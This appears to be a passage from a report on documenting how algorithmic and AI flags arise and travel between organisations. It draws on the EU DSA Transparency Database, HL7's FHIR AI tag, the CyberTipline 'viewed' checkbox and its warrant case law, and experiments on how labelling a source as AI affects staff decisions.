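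Brandes also separates four properties that people easily confuse. *Conformance* means the record has the right structure and passes automatic checks. *Adequacy* means its answers are specific enough to use. "Lease requested 5 March, not received by 19 March" is adequate, while "further checks completed" is not, because it could be written in any file. *Fidelity* means the record is true, for example that the investigator did ask for the lease. *Merits* concern whether suspending the payment was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but it can still document a bad decision, which helps a reviewer find the mistake.

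To illustrate which defects automatic checks can detect, Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records and put one defect in each copy. Schema validation, which checks a record against a formal description of its structure, rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section but none of the other 113. In those, Brandes had emptied an answer, removed a field needed for the particular subject, or broken a link between fields, for example by dating the record 90 days after the decision.

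Brandes stresses that this is not a 31% detection rate for real records. The same person wrote the schema, the records and the defects, and designed those 113 copies to remain valid under the schema. Three further checks caught them, but Brandes had written each one for the kind of defect it caught. A different mix of defects would have given a different percentage.

A record can pass validation and still be empty or false, and one example of each is enough to show this. Brandes produced a record that passed schema validation although all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions were empty. In another record, which passed every check, Brandes had rewritten a dissenting vote and a dissenting model output as agreement. Only a comparison with an outside source, such as a log that the decision-maker didn't write, could expose that. A tamper-evident log would reveal later changes to an entry,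 but not an entry that was false from the start.

A schema can hide the fact that evidence came from a model. Brandes's format offers 17 kinds of evidence, but model output isn't one of them, so Brandes had to record a model output as a "system event". A later reader could mistake that for a routine computer message.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The largest public collection of records with separate fields for detection and decision comes from online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that removes a post or suspends an account to send the user a *statement of reasons*, and to send a version without personal data to the DSA Transparency Database. The European Commission, which runs the database, counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms in the 180 days to early September 2026. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully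 automated.

The European Commission's *Research API*, its guide for researchers who query the database, describes a true-or-false field for automated detection and a separate field for whether the decision was "not", "partially" or "fully" automated. Neither field has an "unknown" option. The guide lists no field for a model's name or version, its score, the threshold, or what a human moderator saw or checked, so the two automation fields hold a small part of the minimum record. The European Commission's *API and Schema* also requires a field of up to 5,000 characters for the facts behind the decision.

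Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023, and compared them with the companies' published transparency reports. The entries confirm that the detection and decision fields cannot replace each other. LinkedIn reported automated detection followed by a human decision in 64% of its statements, while Pinterest reported human detection followed by a partly automated decision in 98%.

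Several companies' entries did not match their own reports:

| Platform | Entries in the database | The company's own report |
|---|---|---|
| X | No automated detection or decision in any statement | 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts automated |
| TikTok | 95% of content removals automatic | 45% of removals automatic, excluding advertisements |
| Facebook | No fully automated decisions; 99% partly automated after automated detection | 94% of removed content removed automatically |
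| Instagram | No fully automated decisions; 93% partly automated after automated detection | 98% of removed content removed automatically |

Some of the gap may come from timing, since the reports and the database covered different periods, which barely overlapped for TikTok. For Facebook and Instagram, the definition of "partly" seems to matter more. Meta, which owns both, has people check the general accuracy of its tools, and Trujillo and colleagues suggest this may be why it avoided the label "fully automated". They disagree with that choice because no human takes part in the individual removal. Their reading is more useful to someone whose post was removed, because that person wants to know whether anybody looked at it.

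X's entries are harder to explain. The company listed about 2.05 million actions over 54 days in its own report, but sent the database only 466,400 statements over 100 days. It also dated every decision to the day the content appeared, which is implausible if people did all the work. The entries in a compulsory field can therefore be complete and still contradict what the same organisation has published elsewhere. The comparison doesn't prove which figures are right, because X wrote both sets.

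Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, studied 131 million statements from 19 to 28 November 2023, covering a wider range of platforms that included shops and app stores. They too found that X never reported automated detection. They also examined the compulsory text about the facts of each decision. Google Shopping had entered the same standard paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, and TikTok had used the sentence "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" in 98.5%. Such entries pass a check for empty fields but contain no facts about the specific item.

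*Trading nuance for scale?* (2025), a later analysis of 439 million statements from eight very large platforms, concluded that the platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. That may well be true, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the platforms' own entries.

Reporting had improved little by the European Parliament elections of June 2024. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements that the same eight social media platforms submitted between March and October that year. All eight filled in the required fields, but TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never used any of the optional ones. X still reported 99% of its moderation as purely manual, again with no delay. On one day in May, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements reporting that it had moderated content before it was published, only about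 0.1% of its statements that day.

Tessa and colleagues wanted to know whether platforms had changed their moderation because of the election. They examined eight unusual peaks in the data and could confidently link only one to the election. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted against many comments and chose the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. Elsewhere, the categories were mostly too vague to tell. One catch-all, "scope of platform service", made up on average 41% of a platform's statements. The current schema no longer has that category, but the most common one in September 2026 was "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

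Brandes applied the ten questions to the schema as it stood in November 2026. The schema has room for full answers about the material, the decision-maker, the rule and the resulting status, and for partial answers about what somebody asserted and what the status does not establish. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone could repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. Platforms must explain how to challenge the decision in the statement they send directly to the user, so the absence of this information from the public copy doesn't mean the user never received it.

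Brandes then used a language model to grade 25 real statements, one from each of 25 platforms and nearly all from 2 November 2026. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item broke the rule, although the schema has a field for that. Under a stricter reading, the number was 24. Only two statements touched on any of the four questions for which the schema has no field. The sample is tiny, and although Brandes checked the model's grading, no second person repeated it.

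In one statement, the platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts. Another platform explained that its moderators did not know when the content had appeared, so it had entered the date of the decision to get the statement uploaded. If the date field had accepted "unknown", the platform could have entered that instead.

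## Carrying the record into other systems and organisations

A complete record is useful only if it reaches the next person who handles the case. Suppose the fictional benefits office refers the suspended rent claim to the city's housing department, which uses different software. The office controls what it sends but not what the department's software stores, displays or prints.

### A tag, a reference or both

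The office can write a *tag*, such as "selected by a model", into the case file it sends. Instead of the tag, or along with it, the office can add a *reference*, such as "record P-2093", which points to a full provenance record in its own system.

| What happens | Tag only | Reference only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receiving program has no field for it | The import drops the tag | The import drops the number | One may survive if the program has a field for it |
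| The office moves or deletes the record, or the recipient has no access to it | The tag survives | The link is dead | The reader knows that a model was involved, but not which one |
| Somebody prints the file | The tag is missing unless the template prints it | The number is missing unless the template prints it | Both depend on the template |
| Somebody passes on the case by phone | The tag is lost unless the caller mentions it | The number is almost certainly lost | Both usually disappear together |
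| The office corrects the record | Every copy of the tag is out of date | The reader finds the corrected version | The tag and the record may contradict each other |

A reference is also useful only if somebody looks it up. A caseworker who sees only "P-2093" can't tell whether it leads to a model's score or a neighbour's phone call, and on a busy day probably won't check. The tag gives the caseworker a reason to check.

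Suppose the office refers 1,000 model-selected cases a year. In 100 of them, somebody phones or retypes the details, and both the tag and the reference are lost. In the other 900, the receiving program drops the tag 10% of the time and, independently, the reference cannot be followed to the record 10% of the time. Sending only a tag or only a reference would lose the origin in 190 cases. Sending both would lose it in 109, including the 100 that were phoned or retyped.

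These rates are invented, but they show why improving the links soon stops helping. Reducing the remaining losses requires people to change their habits. Whoever takes the call should ask what made the office open the case, and record the answer with the caller's name. Paper templates should print the tag in words, with the reference number beside it.

A blog post on health records, *AI use transparency in healthcare* (2025), describes another option, putting the provenance record inside the file it describes. This leaves no link between the two that could break, but every recipient gets every detail, and later corrections don't reach copies already sent.

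### How health data standards mark AI output

Hospitals face the same choice when they exchange patient data. FHIR, a widely used standard from the organisation HL7, divides a health record into units called *resources*, such as a lab result or a care plan. HL7's guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* uses a tag and a separate record to mark data that AI has produced or changed.

The tag is the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It goes in the `meta.security` field, which is at the top of every resource, so a program can check it without knowing the resource's type. If AI produced only one element, such as the diagnosis in a lab report, the sender can mark that element too, but the whole resource still gets the code.

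The separate record is a *Provenance* resource, FHIR's counterpart to the PROV graphs described earlier. It can hold the time, the AI system and its version, the people who checked the output, and the inputs, including the prompt. It points to the lab result, but the lab result doesn't point back. A program that has only observation 1234 therefore has to search for any Provenance that names it as a target:

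```
GET [base]/Provenance?target=Observation/1234&reason=AIAST
```

This works as long as the identifiers match. If the receiving hospital saves the observation under a new identifier and nobody updates the target, the search finds nothing.

An empty result can also mean that nobody wrote a Provenance record. The guide requires the tag on every resource that AI has influenced, but Provenance is optional unless a policy or another rule requires it. The guide therefore forbids receiving programs from inferring that no AI was involved because Provenance is missing. If the data comes from a system that doesn't follow the guide, a missing tag doesn't prove this either, and AI involvement should be recorded as "unknown".

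In a July 2026 draft, HL7 did not make the tag compulsory, because it could have adverse effects in some uses. Senders could rely on Provenance alone, but HL7 warned that this works less well between systems because the recipient always has to check for it. HL7 strongly recommended using both the tag and Provenance.

The tag's meaning also changed. In the July draft, AIAST on a resource meant that AI had produced or altered all of it. In the later text, it means that AI produced or altered at least part of it. The same code on two lab reports could therefore mean different things, and a recipient can only tell which meaning applies by knowing which version of the guide the sender followed. Any shared form carries the same risk, so senders should include the form's version when they send the data.

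The code doesn't show how much AI contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result. It also marks data that AI produced, but not work that AI prompted. If a model alerts a nurse, who then measures the patient's blood pressure, the alert should carry the code but the measurement probably wouldn't. To record that the alert prompted the nurse's visit, the hospital would have to link the measurement to the alert.

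HL7 put a version of the guide to a ballot in January 2026. The compulsory tag comes from the working build of version 1.0.0 as it stood in November. HL7 classes that build as trial use, updates it regularly and does not treat it as an authorised publication, so hospitals can expect the details to change.

### How a CyberTipline report travels

The US CyberTipline has passed flags between organisations since the 1990s. Its reports have led to court cases that document who viewed what at each hand-off.

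Federal law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they find, but not to search for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation, which tries to locate the user and passes the report to the police. Google alone sent 547,875 reports in 2020, according to federal appeals judge Pan (2026) in *United States v. Johnson*.

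Many reports start with *hash matching*. A trained Google employee looks at a file and judges that it appears to be CSAM. Software then calculates the file's *hash value*, a string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, and Google stores the string. When a user uploads a file, the software compares its hash value with the stored ones. After a match, Google sometimes reports the new file without an employee opening it first.

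This is simpler than the benefits office's model because it searches for known files instead of estimating a risk. But the detection is still automated, and the police need to know whether a person has looked at the file. The CyberTipline form has a checkbox labelled "File Viewed by Company" beside each file.

### Why one checkbox can decide whether police need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before a search, but it doesn't restrict private parties. If a company has already looked at something, the police may look at the same thing without a warrant, as long as they don't go further than the company did.

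Two older Supreme Court cases show when investigators need a warrant to examine something a private party has already found. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder, and the Court held that federal agents could reopen it without a warrant. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), someone received a parcel of films by mistake, read the descriptions on the boxes and held a film up to the light, but could not make out what it showed. The Court held that the FBI needed a warrant to watch the films. A file that an employee has opened resembles the parcel in *Jacobsen*. Courts disagree about whether a file that only software has matched is more like that parcel or the films in *Walter*.

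In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, required a warrant unless someone at the platform had viewed the reported file itself. Viewing an identical file belonging to another user, as a Google employee might once have done, was not enough.

The Fourth Circuit reached the same conclusion in March 2026 in *United States v. Lowers* (Thacker, 2026). In September 2019, Google's software matched all 156 files that a user had uploaded to a storage account. An employee opened 31 of them, and Google's report listed which files the employee had opened and which 125 nobody had. An NCMEC employee opened only the same 31 and sent the report to a sheriff's office in Bedford County, Virginia. The report stayed there for about half a year until an investigator traced the account to Chesapeake. Jennifer Rider, a detective there, opened at least three of the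 125 unviewed files without a warrant, and the court held that this was an unlawful search.

The record was correct and stayed intact through every hand-off, but Rider, unlike NCMEC, did not follow the distinction in it. Under the court's reasoning, she could probably have lawfully opened any of the other 31 files. She may well have thought the distinction didn't matter, since in May 2020 the Fifth Circuit had already allowed such searches and the Ninth had not yet ruled against them. The conviction stood because it rested on other files, which investigators found months later through steps the court considered too remote from the unlawful search.

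Thacker also refused to assume that a match meant an identical file. The government had presented no evidence of how accurate Google's software was, and a statement from Google indicated that the software could also match images only "very similar" to each other.

Four months later, the Eleventh Circuit decided the other way in *United States v. Brillhart* (Judge Newsom, 2026). Google had reported four files, three after human review and one after a hash match alone. The match was noted in the report. Katrina Lee, the police officer who received it, took this to mean that nobody had opened that file for the report, but that a person had earlier viewed a file with the same hash value and found it to be apparent CSAM.

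Newsom held that this was enough. In this case an investigator had testified that two files with the same hash value are the same file, and nobody had presented contrary evidence. The software had therefore only repeated an earlier human judgement, and the officer would learn nothing important by looking again.

| Court | Case | Do police need a warrant to open a matched file that nobody at the platform viewed? |
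|---|---|---|
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (2026) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | Yes |
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | No |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (2026) | No |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson* (2026) | Left open |

In *Johnson*, decided on 31 July 2026, Google's software had sent 19 reports covering about 220 files, and NCMEC's software had forwarded them. No person at either organisation had opened a file, and the reports included a note that no Google employee had viewed the files. Google's video tool also flags partial matches and slightly altered copies, so Pan could not tell whether anyone had ever seen the same videos, and knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match. The court did not decide whether the detective had needed a warrant. It upheld the conviction because he had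 relied in good faith on a magistrate judge who told him he did not need one.

In October 2026, Fidell, Hardwicke and colleagues asked the Supreme Court, in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), to decide whether a platform's terms of service can authorise a warrantless government search of a user's files. If the Court rules that they can, the checkbox would become less important, because it would matter much less whether an employee had looked first.

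Until then, a platform filling in the form can't know which rule will apply, because it doesn't know which police force will end up with the report. It can only record the facts that each court might ask about. In the Ninth Circuit, the important fact is whether an employee opened this file. In the Eleventh, it also matters whether an employee viewed the earlier file and whether the match was exact. A single "viewed" box can record only whether an employee opened this file.

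### Why the box is often blank

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* draws on interviews with 66 people from industry, law enforcement and civil society, and on three days of interviews at NCMEC. It found that platforms "often" do not indicate whether anyone viewed a file, but it gives no percentage.

Platforms sometimes leave the box blank because nobody reviewed the material. They have limited staff for reviews, and some want to spare those staff from seeing it again. In other cases, the problem is how the form is filled in. Executives may be unwilling to assign engineers to complete the fields properly, and when staff leave, their successors find little written guidance.

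NCMEC is poorly placed to provide that guidance. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a government entity or agent, so it may not open unviewed files without a warrant either. If it told platforms what to look for or report, they could become government agents too, and their voluntary searches could become warrantless government searches. NCMEC is therefore reluctant to put best practices in writing. Stanford's researchers suggested that a different nonprofit publish the list of important fields.

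A blank box can mean that nobody viewed the file or that somebody viewed it and didn't record it. NCMEC and cautious police forces treat the file as unviewed in either case. This is the safer assumption because, if it is wrong, the police apply for a warrant they didn't need, whereas a box ticked in error could lead them into an unlawful search.

The unnecessary work can still be considerable. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) uses the Stanford interviews to describe a detective's typical day. The detective gets a warrant for an unviewed file and finds a meme that the office has already seen hundreds of times. The form has a "Potential Meme" box, and when it is ticked, NCMEC marks the report as informational so the police can quickly set it aside. Platforms often leave this box blank too. The day described is a composite, so it illustrates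 the problem but doesn't show its extent.

Other information disappears after the report leaves NCMEC. Grossman and colleagues found that NCMEC may mark two reports as linked, but some of the many case management programs police forces use may not display the link. Chat transcripts have no structured field, so some platforms attach them as files. If nobody at the platform has reviewed the attachment, the police may need a warrant to read it.

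Links to the original material can also stop working. When Stanford's researchers did their interviews, platforms had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time the police asked for more. Congress voted in April 2024 to extend the period to a year. In *Lowers*, the report reached Rider almost eight months after Google had sent it. The 156 files survived because Google had sent copies with the report, but a link to files held only on Google's servers could easily have expired.

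### Complaints about tips from Meta

In 2026, officers from the US task forces on internet crimes against children complained about large numbers of unusable tips from Meta's Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. According to Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*, a digest of a Guardian story, some tips contained nothing criminal. Others suggested a crime, but the crucial images, videos or text were missing or redacted. One officer said reports from Instagram had "really skyrocketed" in recent months.

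The officers blamed Meta's AI moderation systems. Meta defended its reporting in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, objecting to NCMEC's description of its programme in March 2026.

The officers are well placed to judge whether a tip is usable, but less able to judge why one is not, because a poor tip can result from a faulty model, a hurried employee or a decision by lawyers to redact. If every report stated how the platform detected the case and whether a person then opened it, NCMEC could compare the groups and find out whether tips without human review were really worse, although even accurate labels would not restore a missing image.

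### The "Generative AI" checkbox

The CyberTipline form also has a box marked "Generative AI". In July 2025, under a headline about a flood of AI-generated images, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had sent 380,000 of the 2025 reports.

Six months later, Bloomberg reported that Amazon had been scanning the data it used to train its AI models, and that the company's reports concerned matches with known CSAM. Amazon said that none of them involved AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, calculates that at least 78% of the reports with a ticked box therefore did not involve AI-generated images. In the meantime, the misunderstanding had appeared in the press release for a Senate bill.

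Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved CSAM. The company said it had deliberately set a broad threshold for matches, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

The remaining 105,000 reports don't provide a reliable count either. NCMEC's technical documentation defines the box as content "believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence", but platforms ticked it when an AI tool had made an image, when a user had typed a request for one, or when a user had uploaded a known image as part of a prompt. If Amazon's account is correct, the number of reports with AI-generated material was between zero and 105,000, and the tick alone can't narrow that range.

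Pfefferkorn urged NCMEC to replace the single box with more precise options. NCMEC replied that it was in the early stages of a technical overhaul that would take several years and allow more detailed reports. It added that platforms decide almost entirely what to enter, so the quality of a report depends on them. Amazon's reports had contained very little information, without even the file or its hash value.

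Better options on the form would have helped an honest sender, but they would not have made Amazon supply the files. The existing form already had a free-text box, and one sentence there about training data would have prevented most of the confusion.

NCMEC also had an obvious reason to ask Amazon for an explanation, because Amazon's AI division had gone from an average of 84 reports a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. Pfefferkorn could not establish whether NCMEC had asked and not received an explanation, or had not asked. An organisation that receives flags can set its own alarm for such jumps and hold back any public statistics until the sender has explained the increase.

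### Designing fields for somebody else's system

**Define a field by an event, not an impression.** "Viewed by company" refers to something that either happened or didn't. "Believed to be generative AI" asks for an opinion and doesn't specify what the AI is supposed to have done. Most vague fields can be rewritten:

| Vague field | Fields tied to an event |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | An AI tool produced this file; we found this file in AI training data; a user uploaded this file to an AI tool |
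| Human reviewed | An employee opened this file before the report, on this date and at this time |
| Hash match | The file matched exactly, or only closely, a file that an employee viewed on this date |
| AI-assisted referral | Rent model 3.2 put this claim on the list of 3 March |

Even whether an event happened can be hard for the sender to establish. An AI company can check whether its own tool produced an image, but a social network usually has to guess. The field therefore needs an "unknown" option and a place to record how the sender knows.

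**No default should imply human review.** Only a recorded action, such as an employee opening the file, should set the field to "yes". The field should also apply to each item separately. In *Lowers*, a single tick for the whole report would have been false for 125 of the 156 files. A program that imports a blank should leave it blank, not change it to "no".

**The sender needs a reason to fill in the record.** With the CyberTipline, the platform pays for the review and for filling in the form, but the police deal with the consequences when a field is left blank. *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, explains that federal law also gives platforms broad immunity for their reports. This immunity protects platforms that make honest mistakes, but it leaves little legal pressure to avoid sending too many reports.

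The benefits office and the housing department have more freedom than NCMEC because they can agree on what a referral must contain. The housing department could send back referrals that don't state their origin, as long as it accepts "unknown" as an answer. It should not give priority to referrals marked "reviewed by a person", because the office's staff would soon learn to tick that box. In return, the housing department could report each month how many referrals from the model, from tip-offs and from random checks led to a confirmed problem. The office needs those figures to judge its model, and it can only get them for referrals that arrived with their origin recorded.

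## What to show frontline staff about where a case came from

When a flagged case arrives with its origin on record, someone still has to choose how much of that record the next colleague sees. The investigator who opens the rent claim in the fictional benefits office could see the words "selected by a model", the score of 0.87, a paragraph on what raised the score, or nothing about the flag. The provenance should contain the origin whatever the screen shows, because a reviewer will need it even if the investigator worked without it.

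### Six options

| Option | What the investigator sees | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | The claim and its documents | The source cannot sway the check | The investigator has to guess the source |
| Origin only | "Selected by a model" | It is clear that nobody has accused the claimant | No sign of how often such flags are right |
| Origin and score | "Selected by a model, score 0.87" | Staff can start with the highest scores | Many people will read 0.87 as an 87% chance |
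| Origin, reasons and past accuracy | The origin, what raised the score, and how often similar flags led to a confirmed error | A place to start, and a warning that most flags lead nowhere | More to read, and the check may cover only what the model picked up |
| Origin after a first view | Nothing about the source until the investigator has recorded an opinion | One human judgement stays separate from the model | Slower, and unsuitable for emergencies |
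| Mixed without labels | Model-selected and random cases in one list | Staff check both groups with the same care | Randomly chosen claimants attract suspicion they haven't earned |

Leaving the label off can affect how investigators treat a claim. They know something put it on their list, and one who guesses that a colleague was worried about it will treat an algorithm's score as an allegation.

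The office can calculate how much mixing the cases misleads staff. Suppose staff confirm an error in 20 of every 100 model-selected claims and in 4 of every 100 random ones. In an unlabelled pile of 4,000 model-selected and 1,000 random claims, they will confirm 840 errors, or about 17 in 100. An investigator who expects that rate will be about right for the model-selected claimants but four times too suspicious of the randomly selected ones.

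The office gets a fair comparison in return. If the list marked the random checks, investigators might skim them. If skimming made them miss half the errors and find 20 instead of 40, the model would seem ten times as good as chance when it is really five times as good. An office that mixes its cases can reduce the unfairness by telling investigators that some were chosen at random, and by revealing each case's origin once the check is finished. It should keep tip-offs out of the mix, because an investigator has to read the allegation to check it.

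### "High risk" or "20 of 100"

The phrase "high risk" leaves out what the risk is and what it is high compared with. At the Dutch benefits agency it had three different meanings. People also differ in the numbers they attach to such words. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that Irwin and Mandel ran with 41 intelligence analysts. Both the analysts and non-experts translated verbal probabilities into numbers inconsistently, and they often confused how likely something was with how confident somebody was about it.

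A score looks more exact but can mislead staff more. A score of 0.87 ranks a claim above one with 0.82, but it doesn't mean the claim has an 87% chance of containing an error unless somebody has adjusted the scores to match real outcomes. The invented office flags claims that score above 0.81, and staff confirm an error in only a fifth of them.

"20 of 100 cases flagged like this were confirmed" avoids both problems and reminds the investigator that the other 80 were not confirmed. "Like this" should mean the same model version and a similar score, and "confirmed" should mean a finding upheld at the end of the whole process, not an investigator's first impression. The figure also needs a comparison, such as 4 in 100 for random checks. Staff who trust the flag may search harder and so confirm more cases, which raises the figure and can increase their trust further.

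For the rent claim, a label could read: "Selected by a model on 3 March. Of 100 claims flagged like this last year, staff confirmed an error in 20. Nobody has reported this claimant." Without the last sentence, a reader might still assume a tip-off. The argument for this wording is mostly common sense. Irwin and Mandel studied analysts, and caseworkers may react differently.

### Experiments that change only the source

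Any origin label may lead staff to follow a flag because it came from a computer (*automation bias*) or discount it for the same reason (*algorithm aversion*). Researchers can test for both by giving two groups the same advice but naming a different source to each.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. Everyone read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to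 believe the score or the evaluation.

| When | Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer: "algorithm" | Dismissed the lowest scorer: "consultants" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Only the difference among the civil servants was statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to automation bias. They answered weeks after the Dutch cabinet had resigned over the childcare benefits affair, and a third of them named that affair as an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the figures were 6.9% and 8.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal made the civil servants wary. That is plausible,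 although a real difference could easily go undetected in a group of 498. If they are right, the same label can have a different effect after bad publicity about algorithms.

They also varied the name of the lowest-scoring teacher. In March 2020, participants of Dutch descent dismissed her in 12.3% of cases when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. The source label made no clear difference to this gap. The evidence for the gap is weak, and among the civil servants the gap was reversed (5.0% with a Moroccan surname, 8.3% with a Dutch one). Still, an office that worries about bias at this step should look at the other information on the screen as well as the origin label.

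Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a similar test with doctors. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a diagnosis written by human experts but labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but their ratings were a poor guide to whether they would follow it. The label made no significant difference to the accuracy of either group's diagnoses.

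*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reports a follow-up study that used only correct advice. The 222 physicians were more accurate overall when the advice was labelled as coming from AI. The improvement was 3% for radiologists and 4% for the others, though neither was statistically significant on its own. Unlike in the earlier study, the radiologists did not rate AI advice lower.

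Van Gerwen and colleagues gave 57 master's students eight reports on software flaws from the Dutch national cyber security centre, each with a recommended risk level. A label attributed the recommendation to either an analyst with 15 years' experience or an algorithm called HackHunter. The odds that a student disagreed were nearly twice as high when the recommendation was attributed to the algorithm, although the students didn't consider the algorithm more biased than the analyst. The findings don't cover working security professionals. Students with some security experience disagreed less with the recommendations in general.

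Ethical advice is a harder test because many people think machines shouldn't give it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used dilemmas from a New York Times column, with answers from the columnist and from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The 642 participants fell into three groups. The first saw only the dilemmas and said in 72.6% of cases that they would rather ask a human. The second saw both answers with their sources and found the columnist's more useful in 53.2% of cases, compared with 46.3% for the third group, which saw the answers without sources.

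The label therefore accounts for about 7 percentage points. The much larger drop from 72.6% reflects two changes, since participants had now read the answers and were also replying to a different question. Asking staff in a survey "would you trust a model's flag?" will probably exaggerate the label's effect once they have a case on the screen.

An intensive care study often cited alongside these doesn't isolate the effect of the label. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) asked 86 doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patient cases on a computer. Compared with seeing no suggestion, seeing an AI's dose changed the amount of fluid they prescribed by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and seeing other doctors' prescriptions changed it by 70. Only the AI's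 effect was statistically significant. But the AI and the other doctors had suggested different doses, so the doses themselves may have mattered more than their source.

The Dutch experiments and the earlier X-ray study date from 2021 or before, when few office workers had used a chatbot. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a more recent meta-analysis, pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for individual treatment, and favoured humans by 0.50 in all other cases. These results suggest that staff may accept a model that sorts boilers for inspection but resent one that picks out claimants. People also stated a stronger preference for AI than their behaviour showed.

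A second meta-analysis found that consumers preferred human advice when they had to act on it but not when they only judged its quality, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) likewise found no aversion among participants who evaluated answers to economic questions. Frontline staff have to act, so they are closer to the group that prefers human advice.

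For an office, the most useful finding is that the effects on decisions are mostly small. Telling staff that a model selected a case seems unlikely to make them obey it or ignore it. One reason for caution is that, as *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* notes, most of this evidence comes from one-off decisions, whereas an investigator may see the same model's flags every day for years.

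### Wrong advice under either label

If the label matters so little, the quality of the advice may matter more. Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, ran five hiring experiments with 1,403 students and personnel staff. Participants read 16 CVs and decided whether each applicant met a list of criteria, which half did. Most participants received a recommendation with each CV, but a control group received none. About a quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

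Two experiments varied whether the source was a colleague called Julia Schmid or a program called AI-Hire. The other three varied whether the program's output included an explanation.

| Experiment | Correct decisions without advice | With correct advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label, students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Source label, personnel staff | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
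| Highlighted text as explanation | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Highlighted text, different time limit | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Charts as explanation | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Wrong advice lowered scores by 9 to 12 percentage points, and correct advice raised them by 3 to 8. If the students in the first experiment reacted to advice the same way at other error rates, it would have to be right about 70% of the time to avoid lowering their scores overall. They scored slightly higher when the advice carried Julia Schmid's name than when it carried AI-Hire's (70.4% against 67.4%), but the gap was no longer significant once Cecil and colleagues allowed for differences between participants. Wrong advice did not clearly lower the students' scores more under one name than the other. Personnel staff scored slightly higher with AI-Hire's name.

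The 2021 X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Radiologists and other physicians both did nearly 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, however it was labelled. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong. But the study had no group without advice, so its figures don't show how much worse the physicians did with wrong advice than they would have done alone.

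Wrong advice does harm however it is labelled, at least when people have little else to go on. It seems to do less harm when people can easily see the contrary evidence. In the Dutch school board experiments, participants saw the score beside a written evaluation that contradicted it, and nearly nine in ten rejected the score. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but an office with limited time would probably gain more by showing the lease next to the flag than by improving the label.

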